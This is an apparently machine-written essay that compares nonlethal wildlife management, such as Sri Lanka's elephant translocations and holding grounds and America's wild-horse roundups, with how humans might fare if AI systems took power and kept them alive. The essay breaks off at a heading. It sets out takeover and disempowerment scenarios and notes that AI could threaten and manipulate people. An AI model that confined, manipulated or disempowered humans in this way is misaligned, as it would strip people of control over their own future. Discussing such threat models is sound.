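# Nonlethal Wildlife Management as a Model of Human Disempowerment by AI

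## The comparison between wildlife management and a world run by AI

In nonlethal wildlife management, people control where wild animals live, what they do or how many there are by methods other than killing, and mostly let them live. This practice bears on what human life might be like if artificial intelligence (AI) systems gained as much power over humans as humans have over other animals, and left humans alive.

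Nobody has seen a world run by AI, so people who try to picture one compare it to how humans treat animals, the only long record of more capable minds living beside less capable ones and holding nearly all the power. Human conquests of other humans are a poorer guide, since both sides had much the same abilities and the losers could learn to use the winners' weapons and laws. Humans have driven some species extinct, farmed others by the billion, bred a few into companions and set land aside for some of the rest, so what the comparison implies depends a good deal on which animal a writer has in mind.

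### Horses, dogs and pets

Most writers who compare humans under AI to animals have chosen domestic animals. The comparison is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius", which The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. Butler applied Darwin's new theory to machinery and argued that humans were building their own successors. Once the machines held supremacy, he wrote, man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He later developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*.

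Butler professed to expect this to go well. He wrote that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly, and that machines would have a reason to treat people the same way, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. The tone is satirical (the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once), but the argument is serious. Butler's reason for expecting kindness holds only while machines depend on people, and that dependence would end once machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought a very remote prospect.

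A century later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was less cheerful. In a 1966 passage since reprinted by Scientific American, he wrote that living alongside "intellectually superior beings" would completely alter what people do and hope for, whether or not people kept some control of the machines. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance. The article is also the source of his famous line, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

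Minsky and the other AI researchers whom Darrach interviewed expected people to lose control gradually rather than through a robot revolt. Economic planners, generals and diplomats would hand their decisions to computers for speed and efficiency, until no country could risk switching the machines off. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him on another point, a forecast that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, so the wording of the pets remark calls for some caution. It rests on Darrach's word, although it fits well enough with what Minsky had published in 1966.

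Another much-repeated version comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, but the popular wording combines his answers to two different questions. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* gives a single sentence in which Shannon foresees humans becoming to robots what dogs are to humans, and then says he is rooting for the machines. In the reprinted text of the interview, Liversidge (1987), *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers was depressing, and Shannon replied, "I am rooting for machines." A little later, Liversidge asked about making friends with a robot. Shannon could imagine that easily, saw no limit to what machines might do, and could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Straight after a question about friendship, this sounds more like a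 casual remark than a warning. Shannon does not seem to have feared the outcome much, since Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a visit in 1989, reports that he doubted machines "would take over".

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, used a comparison with a similar gap in power, but with animals in general rather than pets. In the documentary *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, he said that a very powerful AI would not have to hate humans or want to harm them. He called the way humans treat animals a good analogy, and added that humans love animals. The comparison is uncomfortable because a government can run a road through an elephant's range without having anything against elephants.

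Wild animals are a better comparison than pets for humans under the control of AI. Thousands of years of breeding have fitted dogs to life with people, and the typical pet has an owner who wanted it. Humans who came under AI control would already have homes, habits and plans of their own, as a wild elephant does when a fence goes up across its path. They might also be in the way. Wildlife managers decide every day what to do about animals that have their own purposes and cause trouble, but that they would rather not kill, and an AI system could face the same problem with eight billion people.

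### Takeover, disempowerment and catastrophe

Three terms from the debate about AI need defining. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize effectively all power, against the intentions of the people who built them. *Disempowerment* means that humans are still alive but have lost meaningful influence over their collective future. It is permanent if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other permanent loss.

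One of these can happen without the others. A takeover might kill everyone, leaving nobody to live without power. People might also lose their influence without any seizure of power, by delegating one decision after another to machines that do the job better, as Darrach's interviewees described. Philosophers disagree about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if everyone stayed alive and comfortable, since that depends on what "potential" includes.

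### The manager's tools

The *manager* is the body, such as a wildlife agency, park or zoo, that decides what happens to the animals. Managers have six main ways to control or keep animals without intending to kill them.

| Tool | What the manager does | Aim | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving (*translocation*) | Catches an animal and releases it somewhere else | To end a conflict at the place of capture, or to restock an area | Farmers and residents near the place of capture; sometimes the species |
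| Fencing | Puts a barrier around the animals or around what they raid | To keep animals and people apart | People outside the fence; animals too, if it keeps poachers out |
| *Hazing* | Drives animals away with noise, projectiles or pursuit | To make them avoid a place | Residents and growers; the animal, if the alternative is a bullet |
| Birth control | Treats animals so that they do not conceive, often by *immunocontraception*, a vaccine that makes the immune system block fertilisation or reproductive hormones | To slow the growth of a population without a cull | The manager, other users of the land, and the plants and animals that share it |
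| Lifelong holding | Keeps animals in pens, pastures or zoos until they die | To take them off the land for good, or to keep them for display or breeding | Other users of the land; visitors; a public that objects to killing |
| Protection under watch | Sends guards, trackers and vets to follow animals that still live in the wild | To keep a rare population going | The animals, and the people who value or earn money from them |

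In most rows, people's interests come first, and the animal benefits by staying alive. One typical failure of the tools is *homing*, in which a moved animal heads back to where the manager caught it. Many programmes allow *last-resort killing* when every other method fails, so a mostly nonlethal programme may still shoot some animals. "Nonlethal" describes the manager's preferred method, but some animals die even under that method, for instance during capture or from hunger in an unfamiliar place.

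*Animal Welfare in Predator Control* (Nunny, 2020) reviews how Europeans deal with wolves, bears, lynxes, wolverines and seals. It found that managers seldom choose methods on the basis of unbiased studies. Their choices also depend on cost, practicality, ethical acceptability and beliefs about what will work, and they sometimes spend money on methods that do nothing or make matters worse. Some methods do have evidence behind them. An evaluation by Khorozyan and Waltert, cited in the review, rated electric fences, guard animals, shock devices and protective collars among the most effective ways to protect livestock. The review also cites a worldwide assessment of bear management plans, which found that the plans largely ignored the bears' welfare.

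### How an animal's fate is measured

Researchers who want to know how managed animals fare have several things to count, and each can mislead when taken alone.

Survival is the share of animals still alive after a set time, ideally compared with a similar group that the manager left alone. Lifespan is how long the animals live. Captivity can lengthen it by removing hunger and predators, so a long lifespan is weak evidence that an animal lives well. Range, the area an animal uses over a season or a year, is the closest of these measures to freedom of movement, and a fence can shrink it without affecting survival. Breeding shows whether a population can last, but under a birth control programme a fall in births only means that the treatment is working.

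Two other measures are closer to the animal's experience. The first is the level of stress hormones such as cortisol, which can be measured in blood, dung and hair. These hormones rise with fear, but also with exertion and mating, so a single high reading means little without a baseline. The second is abnormal repetitive behaviour, which is prolonged pacing, swaying or bar-biting with no visible purpose. It is common in cages and rare in the wild, so it is good evidence that something is wrong or used to be. The habit can outlast the conditions that produced it.

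Welfare scientists try to combine such signs into one judgement. Nunny describes the Five Domains model, in which an assessor looks at an animal's nutrition, environment, health and behaviour, and from these infers the fifth domain, its mental state. Sharp and Saunders turned the model into a score for pest control methods. The assessor rates a method's overall impact on welfare, from none to extreme, and how long that impact lasts, from seconds to weeks. Together, these ratings give a number from 1 (most humane) to 8 (least humane). For a lethal method, the assessor adds a letter from A to H for how much the animal suffers after the killing method is applied and how long it takes to lose consciousness. Where the facts are unclear, the assessor must assume that the animal suffers.

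Two features of this scale matter for the comparison with AI. Its longest duration is "weeks", while a fence or a holding pen can last for the rest of an animal's life. It also measures suffering but not loss of life. A shot that kills instantly, with no distress beforehand, would get the best possible score, 1A, although the animal loses the rest of its life. A manager who cared only about minimising suffering would not object to painless killing.

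Data on the welfare effects of wildlife management are also scarce, and Nunny found the shortage particularly marked for nonlethal methods, which matter most to this comparison. Nunny reasoned that a deterrent might push a wolf out of an area where it knows the terrain and the prey, and leave it hungry or stressed for a while, but perhaps do no lasting harm if it finds other food. Fieldwork would be needed to show how often each of these happens.

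Population size is a different kind of measure because it doesn't describe any individual. A herd can grow even when its members are thin, frightened and confined. Birth control can shrink a herd while each animal in it eats better. Conservation organizations mostly count populations, which is reasonable for people who want a species to last, but a rising count is no evidence that the animals are doing well.

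The claim that humanity would survive describes a population, so it could be true even if very few people remained. Suppose an AI system kept eight million people alive out of today's eight billion. Humanity would not be extinct, and by the standards of wildlife conservation a stable population of eight million large mammals would be a great success. But the human population would have fallen by 99.9%, whether through killing, neglect or a long ban on births. The figure of eight million also doesn't show how the remaining people lived. Anyone who forecasts that AI would spare humanity still has to say how many people it would spare and what their lives would be like.

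### What an analogy of this kind can establish

Wildlife programmes are useful for this comparison because they are real cases. They show how animals respond to a barrier, what happens to a method once animals get used to it, and what managers do with animals in their care when money runs short. They also show trade-offs, such as the one between an animal's safety and its freedom to roam. Someone reasoning about AI from first principles could easily miss these mechanisms and trade-offs, or assume that a manager who means no harm will cause none.

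The programmes alone cannot provide a probability that AI systems would keep humans alive or treat them decently. The elephants of Sri Lanka and South Africa, America's wild horses, Cape Town's baboons and the mountain gorillas are all animals that somebody had already decided to spare. The species that people wiped out have no programmes to study, so these cases cannot show that the powerful usually spare the weak.

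The sample is also narrow because every manager in it is human. Human managers tend to sympathise with large mammals, and they answer to courts, donors and voters who also sympathise with these animals. An AI system might or might not have some counterpart to that sympathy, and studying more wildlife programmes would not help determine which, because humans run all of them.

Humans, unlike wild animals, can also negotiate. A ranger cannot explain to an elephant that staying west of the road would spare it the noise and the chase, and the elephant cannot promise to stay there. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they could strike bargains that might make fences and pursuit unnecessary. AI systems could just as easily use language to threaten and manipulate people, which wildlife managers cannot do to animals.

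## Sri Lanka's elephants: moved, driven and fenced

Sri Lanka has about 7,450 wild elephants, and as many as 70% of them live outside protected areas, among farms and villages. They eat rice and garden crops, break into houses with stored grain, and sometimes kill people. People shoot, poison and electrocute elephants, and other elephants die under trains or in wells. An average of 138 people and 402 elephants have died each year since 2019, according to KSL's *In Sri Lanka, human-elephant conflict takes deadly toll*, a Reuters report from October 2026. *Problem-Elephant Translocation* (Fernando, Leimgruber and colleagues, 2012) reported about half that toll, over 70 people and 200 elephants a year.

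In Galgamuwa, in the northwest, a 14-kilometre electric fence separates elephants from more than 2,000 families. The school opens half an hour late so that children are not outside when elephants may be nearby, and families schedule weddings and funerals around the same risk. In December 2025 an elephant came to eat mangoes in the garden of Thilakaratne Bandara, a wildlife officer who helps repair the fence. It broke Bandara's leg and trampled his wife, whose right leg had to be amputated. Bandara told Reuters that he did not hate the elephant, which was hungry because of what humans had done.

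The Department of Wildlife Conservation manages Sri Lanka's elephants. Since 1959 the official aim has been to confine them to protected areas, and the department has used trucks to move single males, drives to move whole herds, and electric fences to keep them from returning. The Presidential Committee's *National Action Plan for the Mitigation of Human-Elephant Conflict* (2020) calls this effort a complete failure because people still lived in 70% of the elephants' range after sixty years. Prithiviraj Fernando, the biologist who led the 2012 study, also chaired the committee, so the two sources are not independent.

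### Moving a problem elephant

Female elephants and their young live in herds, while adult males live mostly alone. Males raid crops more often, because rich food helps them grow large and large males have an advantage in breeding. Some also break into houses and attack people who confront them. Wildlife managers call these males "problem elephants" and blame them for most of the damage.

To move an elephant, a team led by vets shoots it with a tranquilliser dart, loads it onto a truck and drives it to a national park. The team releases it there one to three days after capture. This is a *hard release*, meaning that the elephant isn't first kept in an enclosure to get used to the place. When Fernando and colleagues wrote, the department was moving about 14 elephants a year, and about 6% of elephants died during capture or transport.

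Moving an elephant is supposed to rid a village of a dangerous animal and save the animal from villagers who might kill it. Fernando and colleagues write that, in practice, public and political pressure drives the decision, and that the department can easily catch the wrong elephant. Most raids happen at night, when nobody can be sure which male did the damage. The team usually captures an elephant days or weeks later, and the culprit may have wandered off by then.

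### Twelve moved males and twelve residents

Fernando and colleagues put GPS collars on 12 adult males that the department moved between 2006 and 2010. The department moved two of them twice and one three times, making 16 releases in all, at distances of roughly 33 to 289 kilometres. For comparison, the researchers collared 12 adult males that stayed in their home ranges. Ten of these residents were also problem elephants. A comparison with peaceful males could not have separated the effects of being moved from the elephants' existing tendency to cause trouble.

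The department moved one male, called Homey, three times. In March 2006 it released him in Yala National Park, 48 kilometres from where it had caught him. He broke through the electric fence on the park boundary on the third day and was home by the fifth. In October the department took him to Udawalawe National Park, about the same distance away. He broke out on day 39 and was home two days later. In August 2007 the department took him 162 kilometres to Maduru Oya National Park. He left on the third day and covered 62 kilometres towards home in four days, but then he entered a town, and people chased him back to where he had been released. He settled at the edge of the park and raided the villages around it. People shot him repeatedly, and he died of his wounds 15 months after the third move.

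A younger male, Brigadier, left the same park on his first day and walked 96 kilometres in a steady direction to the sea, where he started swimming. The Sri Lanka Navy happened to spot him five kilometres from shore, and scuba divers put a noose on him underwater to bring him back to land. Brigadier settled in a new area, kept causing trouble, and died six months later after falling into a well.

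The researchers sorted the elephants into three groups.

| Group | Males | Releases | What they did after release | Males that died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homers | 3 | 5 | Returned to the place of capture, or headed for it | 1 |
| Wanderers | 5 | 6 | Travelled long distances without getting home | 2 |
| Settlers | 4 | 5 | Took up a new range in or near the park | 2 |

Settling mostly moved the trouble to new villages, even though it looks like success. A settler named Ekes lived for at least 1,009 days after his release, but after first leaving the park he spent only 35 days back inside it. He hid in the forest by day and raided villages at night. Another settler, Nalagiri, did much the same until somebody shot him dead five months after his release.

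After 14 of the 16 releases, the elephant left the park, having stayed between one day and almost nine months. After the other two, somebody shot the elephant dead inside the park. None of the releases achieved the department's aim of keeping a living elephant in a park.

The most likely explanation for why the elephants left is that an elephant is attached to the particular place it knows, and an equally good place elsewhere is no substitute. All the parks had plenty of water and wild fodder, as well as herds of females. The researchers saw no fights with the elephants already living there, and two of the newcomers kept company with resident males. The direction of travel is weak evidence for attachment to home. In 11 of the 16 releases, the elephant spent its first ten days on the side of the release point that faced home, but chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in ten.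 The successful homing trips are better evidence. A male named Chandi walked 93 kilometres back to his place of capture in 29 days, which is hard to explain by chance.

The moved males used 1,090 square kilometres on average, against 282 for the residents, but much of this was a search for home rather than a sign of freedom. Chandi covered more than 4,100 square kilometres on the way back and only 336 once he had arrived. The averages also exaggerate the difference, because two males with very large ranges raise the moved males' average. By the researchers' figures for each release, the median was about 550 square kilometres for the moved males and 184 for the residents. Tracking periods also ranged from 17 days to nearly three years, and elephants tracked for shorter periods had less time to cover ground.

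Five of the 12 moved males died, four from gunshots and one in the well. One resident died, also from a gunshot. Fernando and colleagues calculated 0.44 deaths per elephant per year of tracking for the moved males and 0.10 for the residents. With so few animals, chance could account for some of the difference. If the six deaths had fallen at random among the 24 elephants, five or more would have been in the moved group about one time in 13. The moved males' rate is also somewhat inflated because it includes Homey, who died long after his last 17 days of tracking. Leaving him out lowers it to about 0.35.

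Even so, the harm is probably real. Adult males in Sri Lanka die at a rate of 7 to 8% a year. The researchers tracked the moved elephants for a combined 11.5 years, so at that rate they should have seen about one death. They saw four, not counting Homey. The causes of death also fit the explanation, since an elephant in unfamiliar country is more likely to wander into towns, get shot or fall into wells.

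The moved males killed five people, and four of these males entered major towns. No resident did either. This is the weaker comparison, because a capture usually follows a serious incident such as a human death, so the department may have moved the most dangerous males in the first place. Ten of the residents were also problem elephants, which makes the two groups more alike, but the department had let those ten stay where they were, so they may have been less dangerous.

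The study covers only males, because Sri Lanka translocates only males, so it doesn't show how females would cope. It also provides little evidence of what the elephants experienced, because GPS collars record only location. Fernando and colleagues presume that the moved elephants suffered extreme stress, which seems reasonable. They concluded that translocation defeats both of its purposes and recommended phasing it out. Until then, they wrote, managers should track every elephant they move and have a plan for when things go wrong.

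### Homing and failure in other species

Fernando and colleagues cite studies that also found homing in bears, cougars, wolves, foxes, deer, elephant seals, eagles, crocodiles, Gila monsters and newts. Wolves, bears, foxes and Gila monsters are less likely to return the farther people move them. In the elephant study, distance made no clear difference, but age may have. Three of the five mature males returned home or were on their way, and none of the seven younger ones did.

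Moved predators often go back to killing livestock. Managers caught and moved four leopards that had raided livestock, and three resumed raiding. Of four Amur tigers moved for the same reason, two went straight to places where people lived. Moving wolves in the northwestern United States largely failed to keep them away from livestock. Moving animals may even spread the conflict. In the crowded Indian countryside, Athreya and colleagues found that conflict with leopards was correlated with translocations. This could be simply because officials move more leopards where there is more conflict, but it also fits what happened in Sri Lanka, where the elephants took their habits to new villages.

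Two of the moved elephants, Galli and Wasaba, did not raid crops after release. Fernando and colleagues suggest that they may never have been raiders and that the department had caught the wrong animals. Both still caused some other conflict, and Wasaba entered a major town.

Some translocations do work, but mostly those meant to restock an area that has lost a species. Conservationists usually release these animals into habitat where no established population already uses the food and space. They also want the animals to stay and breed, and it matters less if the animals go on behaving as they did before. Muskoxen introduced to northern Quebec survived about as well as residents, and their numbers grew quickly. A problem elephant, by contrast, arrives in a park already full of elephants. It also brings its old habits and its attachment to home, which choosing a better park would not change.

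A *soft release*, in which managers first keep the elephant in an enclosure at the new site, may help less than one would hope. In some cases, African elephants released this way still left the area. Fernando and colleagues doubt that the method would help much with problem elephants, because even an elephant that settles in can go on raiding.

### Herds driven into parks

A truck can carry one male, but removing a herd requires a drive, in which people chase the elephants across country towards a park. The largest drives covered hundreds of square kilometres and lasted months, sometimes more than a year. The government used them to clear land for irrigation and farming, and the last big one took place in 2005 and 2006.

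According to the Presidential Committee, drives remove herds of females and calves and some of the more placid males, but leave behind almost all the males that cause the trouble. Months of harassment make those males much more aggressive towards people. No drive has ever cleared an area of elephants for good.

The outcome could be much worse for the herds. Sri Lanka's parks already held about as many elephants as their vegetation could feed before the drives brought in more. Collars showed that herds behind a new fence stayed in a small part of the park, on the side nearest their old home. They ate all the food there and starved. Herds that had always lived in the park also starved, because the newcomers had eaten the food they depended on.

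Hundreds of elephants used to gather every dry season at Handapanagala, in the southeast. In the 1990s officials drove these herds into Yala National Park and fenced them in. That gathering no longer happens, but people around Handapanagala still have serious trouble with elephants.

The size of the loss is uncertain because the committee gives no count of the elephants that starved, and much of its evidence on drives comes from an unpublished report by Fernando's own research centre. But the mechanism is plausible, and the committee included the serving head of the wildlife department, which had run the drives.

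The state meant the elephants no harm, but it could not afford the food to keep them alive in the parks where it had moved them. The committee estimated that making a park support one more elephant would cost about 2.4 million rupees a year, or 9.6 billion rupees a year for the roughly 4,000 elephants it estimated were living among people. It judged this unaffordable, and also bad for the other plants and animals in the parks.

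Many of the department's park fences also follow the legal boundary of its land and have elephant habitat on both sides. A herd on the outer side loses part of its range and looks for food in the nearest fields, which have no fence. Males often get through the fences. At Udawalawe, Ranjeewa, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Electric fence crossing by elephants in Udawalawe, Sri Lanka*, set up cameras at 18 fence posts and an open gate and analysed 3,097 photographed crossings. They identified 77 adult males and only 12 adult females among the elephants that crossed. The fence holds back the herds much more than the males, who do most of the raiding.

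Villagers still carry out smaller drives, chasing elephants out of their fields with firecrackers that the government hands out free. The government bought about 1.64 million in 2024, according to the Department of Wildlife Conservation's *2024 Performance Report*. When elephants get used to the noise, officers use shotguns. The committee expected firecrackers to make the conflict worse in the long run, but kept them for the time being because the public relied on them.

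### The holding ground at Horowpathana

Once it was clear that problem males would not stay in national parks, the department built *holding grounds*, areas enclosed by very strong fences where captured males are meant to spend the rest of their lives. The first, at Lunugamvehera in 2009, covered about 25 square kilometres, but it failed and the department abandoned it. The second, at Horowpathana in the north, has been taking elephants since 2013.

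The site covers only 10 square kilometres, and the plan was to keep 30 males there. Each of the 12 resident males in the 2012 study had a range of at least about 63 square kilometres. Elephants share ground, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 30 large bulls in so small a space would need people to bring or grow food for them.

*An elephant-sized mess in Horowpothana* (Chamara, 2021) describes a state audit of the holding ground covering October 2015 to September 2019. A count in June 2019 found nine of the 52 elephants held there. Twelve had died, five of them from malnutrition, and the department did not know whether the other 31 had died or escaped. The auditors also found that nobody had worked out how many elephants the land could feed before choosing the number 30, that the animals were in poor health, and that the department had not followed up on their condition.

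Fernando told Chamara that the true number of missing elephants was probably higher, because the audit left out the first two years. Survival matters a good deal to a bull confined for life, but Fernando also pointed out that such a bull can't breed or play any part in the ecosystem, so for conservation it makes no difference whether he is alive.

The few elephants that researchers tracked at Horowpathana did not settle there. The department released three with collars, and according to the Presidential Committee, all of them stayed close to the fence and left most of the enclosure unused. One lost his collar after 107 days, another died inside the enclosure, and the third escaped and returned to the place where the department had caught him.

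The department seems to have known this. *Abandoning conservation for control*, an opinion piece by Weerawardane, a member of a Sri Lankan conservation society, describes a public meeting in November 2018 about a new holding ground at Lunugamvehera. The department accepted at the meeting that such places do nothing for conservation, but said it needed one to satisfy political and social pressure. Weerawardane puts the cost of the new enclosure at close to a billion rupees and its size at about 35 square kilometres, all of it taken from a national park where other elephants already live.

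Horowpathana was still in use long after the audit. A Reuters photograph from June 2025 shows a male elephant on a truck bound for it, after villagers in Naula complained of damage and said they were afraid of him. In October 2025 a member of parliament asked the environment minister how many elephants were inside, and whether the minister knew that the enclosure blocked an elephant route, diverting other elephants through farmland. The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Establishment of Horowapathana Elephant Holding Ground* (2025), the published record of the question, contains no answer.

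### Fences around people and crops

The committee's main proposal in 2020 was for the government to help people fence their own villages and fields instead of enclosing the elephants, which could then use the land in between. This requires managers to give up the idea that elephants belong only in parks.

One version, the village fence, is permanent and runs along the edge of the gardens. The other, the rice-field fence, goes up when farmers plant and comes down at harvest. Fernando, Ekanayaka and colleagues explain how to build the seasonal kind in *Community-Based Seasonal Electric Fences for Human-Elephant Coexistence* (2025). Two wires carry short pulses of 6,000 to 9,000 volts at a very low current, enough to give an elephant a painful shock without injuring it. The materials cost about $1,500 for the power unit plus $1,000 per kilometre of fence. The farmers put the fence up themselves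 and should pay at least a quarter of the cost of the materials, because people look after a fence they have paid for.

Removing the fence after the harvest matters as much as putting it up. Elephants then come in to eat the leftovers, which are an important food for them, and use the empty fields as safe paths. A permanent fence would keep them out and push them towards other farmers' crops. It would also stand unwatched for months, giving elephants time to learn how to break it. During the growing season, farmers are in the fields to keep the wires clear of plants, and they still stand guard at night, though less than before. The committee describes a similar arrangement, which it calls a "time-share", on land where farmers grow crops only in the rainy season and elephants feed in the dry season.

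By 2020 about 50 villages and 25 rice tracts had such fences, some of which had worked for up to 12 years. The Department of Agrarian Development built more than 200 seasonal fences in 2024 and planned another 200 for 2025. An irrigation project, CSIAP (2025), reports 512 solar-powered ones, though the two counts may overlap. The claim that the fences work comes largely from the people who designed them, and an independent comparison of fields with and without fences would make it much stronger. But the reasoning is sound, because a fence around a field protects what people care about while the elephant outside keeps its home, its companions and most of its food.

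The older approach continues. The wildlife department maintains about 5,000 kilometres of electric fence, up from about 4,500 in 2020, and many of its fences stand where the committee said they should not. The 2027 budget sets aside another 250 million rupees to build and repair electric fences.

Xinhua's *Sri Lanka reports 20 pct drop in elephant deaths in 2026* (2026) gives 332 deaths up to 27 November, down from 415 in the same period of 2025. People had shot 48 elephants by then, compared with 84 in the whole of 2024. The environment minister credited the government's measures. That may be right, but one better year is weak evidence, and nobody has separated the effect of the new fences from that of other changes. Although hundreds of elephants die every year, the population has grown by 27% in about a decade, according to the latest census.

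The committee expected elephants to disappear eventually from any area that people develop fully. They had already vanished from about 15% of their range over the previous sixty years, mainly because of development. The committee wrote that the herds disappear first, probably because females with less food have fewer calves and more of the calves die. The males remain for a while, in constant conflict with people, and then disappear too. The committee offered its fences as a way to manage the conflict during the decades that this would take.

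## America's wild horses: rounded up and kept for life

The United States government feeds the wild horses it takes off public land, whereas Sri Lanka's government could not afford to feed the elephants it crowded into parks. In May 2026 the United States was keeping about 58,000 wild horses and burros (small donkeys of the western deserts) in corrals and pastures, most of them for life. Keeping them takes up most of the budget for managing wild horses, which leaves little for slowing the growth of the herds still on the land.

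The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) manages the wild horses. It is the Interior Department agency that runs about 245 million acres of public land, mostly in the West. The Forest Service has about 9,000 more animals on its own land.

### The law and the permitted number

The Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act of 1971 protects the animals from hunting and capture by private citizens and puts the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) and the Forest Service in charge of them. For each herd, BLM sets an *appropriate management level*, a range with a lower and an upper limit, and the Act requires it to remove the excess. BLM's *Program Data* defines the level as the number of animals that can thrive in balance with the land's other resources and uses, which include livestock grazing, wildlife habitat, recreation and energy development. A herd can therefore be over its limit on land that could feed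 it if ranchers grazed fewer cattle there.

The upper limits add up to 25,592 animals. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) estimated that 85,466 were on the range in March 2026 (61,523 horses and 23,943 burros), more than three times the maximum. According to BLM's *Herd Area and Herd Management Area Statistics* (2026), the herd areas designated in the early 1970s cover 43.5 million acres of BLM land, but the agency now manages horses and burros on 25.6 million acres.

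Advocates for the horses dispute the limits. Wild Horse Education's *Review of the 2026 BLM Wild Horse and Burro Population Estimates Report* (2026) argues that most of them date from 1982 to 1995 and reflect pressure from ranchers more than ecology. It cites a 2013 review by the National Academy of Sciences, which found that BLM had not based the limits on rigorous or consistent data about the range. Some of the limits are very low. At Carter Reservoir in northern California, the limit is 25 to 35 horses, and BLM counted 473. Wild Horse Education warns that a herd of 25 is too small to stay genetically healthy.

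Half of the animals live in Nevada. Wild Horse Education estimates that they eat about a quarter as much forage as BLM allots to private livestock there, and that they would eat about 8% as much if their numbers were at the upper limit. The calculation is rough because it assumes that a burro eats as much as a horse and compares what the horses eat with what ranchers are allowed to use, which may be more than their cattle eat. But even if the true proportion were twice as high, livestock would have most of the forage. The balance may now be shifting further towards ranchers. Kuhn (2026) criticises an October order by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum on those grounds in *New Secretarial Order Prioritizes Grazing Above All Else on Public Lands*, a press release from a conservation group.

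### A roundup in Colorado

In August 2026 BLM rounded up horses southwest of Meeker, Colorado. It estimated that 1,145 were living there, on land with a management level of 135 to 235. *Federal government thins the herds of wild horses in Colorado* (Sieg, 2026) describes how a helicopter pilot searches the sagebrush for a band of horses and then flies in close. The horses run from the noise towards a pen. A few reared up at the helicopter, and some got away. Crews loaded the captured horses onto trailers and drove them to a temporary holding site. From there trucks took them to a corral in Wheatland, Wyoming, where staff examine, vaccinate and mark new arrivals.

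The Bureau of Land Management's *2026 Piceance-East Douglas/West Douglas Wild Horse Gather* (2026) records the operation day by day. Over 30 days, crews caught 894 horses, shipped 880 and released six stallions. BLM had planned to return 14 horses to the range and give ten of them birth control, but the daily reports list no treatments.

Nine horses died, about 1% of those caught. BLM put down six for conditions it judged older than the roundup, such as blindness, a badly healed neck injury and a broken shoulder blade. Of the other three, a mare was fatally injured in a trailer, a colt was found dead at the holding site, and another mare died suddenly, probably of heart disease. So about one horse in 300 died of something the roundup may have caused. The true figure could be higher if any of the "pre-existing" injuries happened during the chase, and the count excludes any deaths after the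 trucks left for Wyoming.

Roundups also break up the horses' social groups, which a death count doesn't measure. Wild horses live in bands, typically a stallion with a few mares and their young. BLM returns very young foals to their mothers, but according to Sieg the other members of a band will probably never be together again. The shipping records fit this account. On 11 August the trucks carried 29 mares, 16 foals and no stallions, and on 12 August they carried 39 stallions and no other horses.

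### Adoption, sale or storage

What happens next depends largely on whether anybody wants the horse.

| Destination | Animals | Price or cost | Federal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 4,330 in fiscal 2025 | Adopter usually pays at least $25 | Lasts until the adopter gets title, normally after a year |
| Sale | 3,718 in fiscal 2025 | Buyer pays as little as $25 | Ends at once |
| Corral | 20,350 in May 2026 | About $5 a day to BLM (2020) | Continues |
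| Pasture | 37,675 in May 2026 | About $2 a day to BLM (2020) | Continues |

Some adoptions go very well. Cindy Day, a volunteer who helps BLM with the Colorado herd, bought a small ranch for Moses, a grey horse she had adopted after an earlier roundup. She told Sieg that Moses was "horrifically wild" when he arrived but has learned to trust her. Day used to hate roundups and now considers them a sad necessity.

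There are not enough people like Day, so in 2019 BLM began paying adopters $1,000 per animal. Some adopters then sold their horses at auction. *BLM ramped up wild horse removals. Costs soared* (Streater, 2025) reports that a 2021 New York Times investigation found "truckloads" of them there. BLM said it had no credible evidence that any adopted animal had reached a slaughterhouse in Mexico or Canada. The payments stopped after a federal judge in Colorado, William J. Martinez, ruled in March 2025 that they broke federal law and that BLM's safeguards against such resales were too weak.

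The ruling protected horses from one kind of bad owner, but it also made them harder to place. Adoptions fell by 836 in fiscal 2025, while sales, which give the animals the least protection, rose by 2,209 to almost two and a half times the previous year's total. Other factors, including pressure to cut costs, could have contributed to these changes.

That route dates from 2004, when Congress told BLM to sell, "without limitation", any captured animal that was over ten years old or had failed to find an adopter three times. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Under Trump, protected wild horses are going to slaughter* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, explains that the second condition is easy to meet because BLM lists hundreds of horses at a time on its website, and a horse that nobody takes in three one-week listings becomes eligible for sale.

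BLM's policy is not to sell to slaughterhouses or their suppliers, and buyers must sign a promise not to slaughter the horse or knowingly sell it to anyone who will. But someone who later buys the horse from them has made no such promise. The United States has had no horse slaughter plants since 2007, so traders export the animals alive. A horse that cost $25 can fetch up to $750 at a plant.

In March 2026 BLM sent 68 mustangs, which it had kept for years at a feedlot in Idaho, to a livestock trader in Ohio to whom it has sold about 500 horses. Two cattle trucks took the mustangs away at midnight the next day, and the trader would not tell reporters where they went. He denied selling any horses for slaughter. Inspectors at the Canadian border had photographed horses with government brands in trucks belonging to a large exporter of slaughter horses, but the trader denied that these had come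 from him.

The photographs are good evidence that some wild horses end up in the slaughter trade, but they can't show how many. Roll Call's *Congress looks to stop horsing around on wild mustangs and burros* (2026) reports that the investigation could trace dozens or more of the thousands sold to that trade, directly or indirectly. BLM has since tightened its contract. According to Western Livestock Journal's *BLM invests in fertility control for wild horses* (2026), buyers must now certify that they will not "knowingly, carelessly, or negligently" pass an animal to someone who may turn it into commercial products. This makes it riskier for the first buyer to resell a horse without asking questions, but it still doesn't bind later buyers.

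### Life in holding

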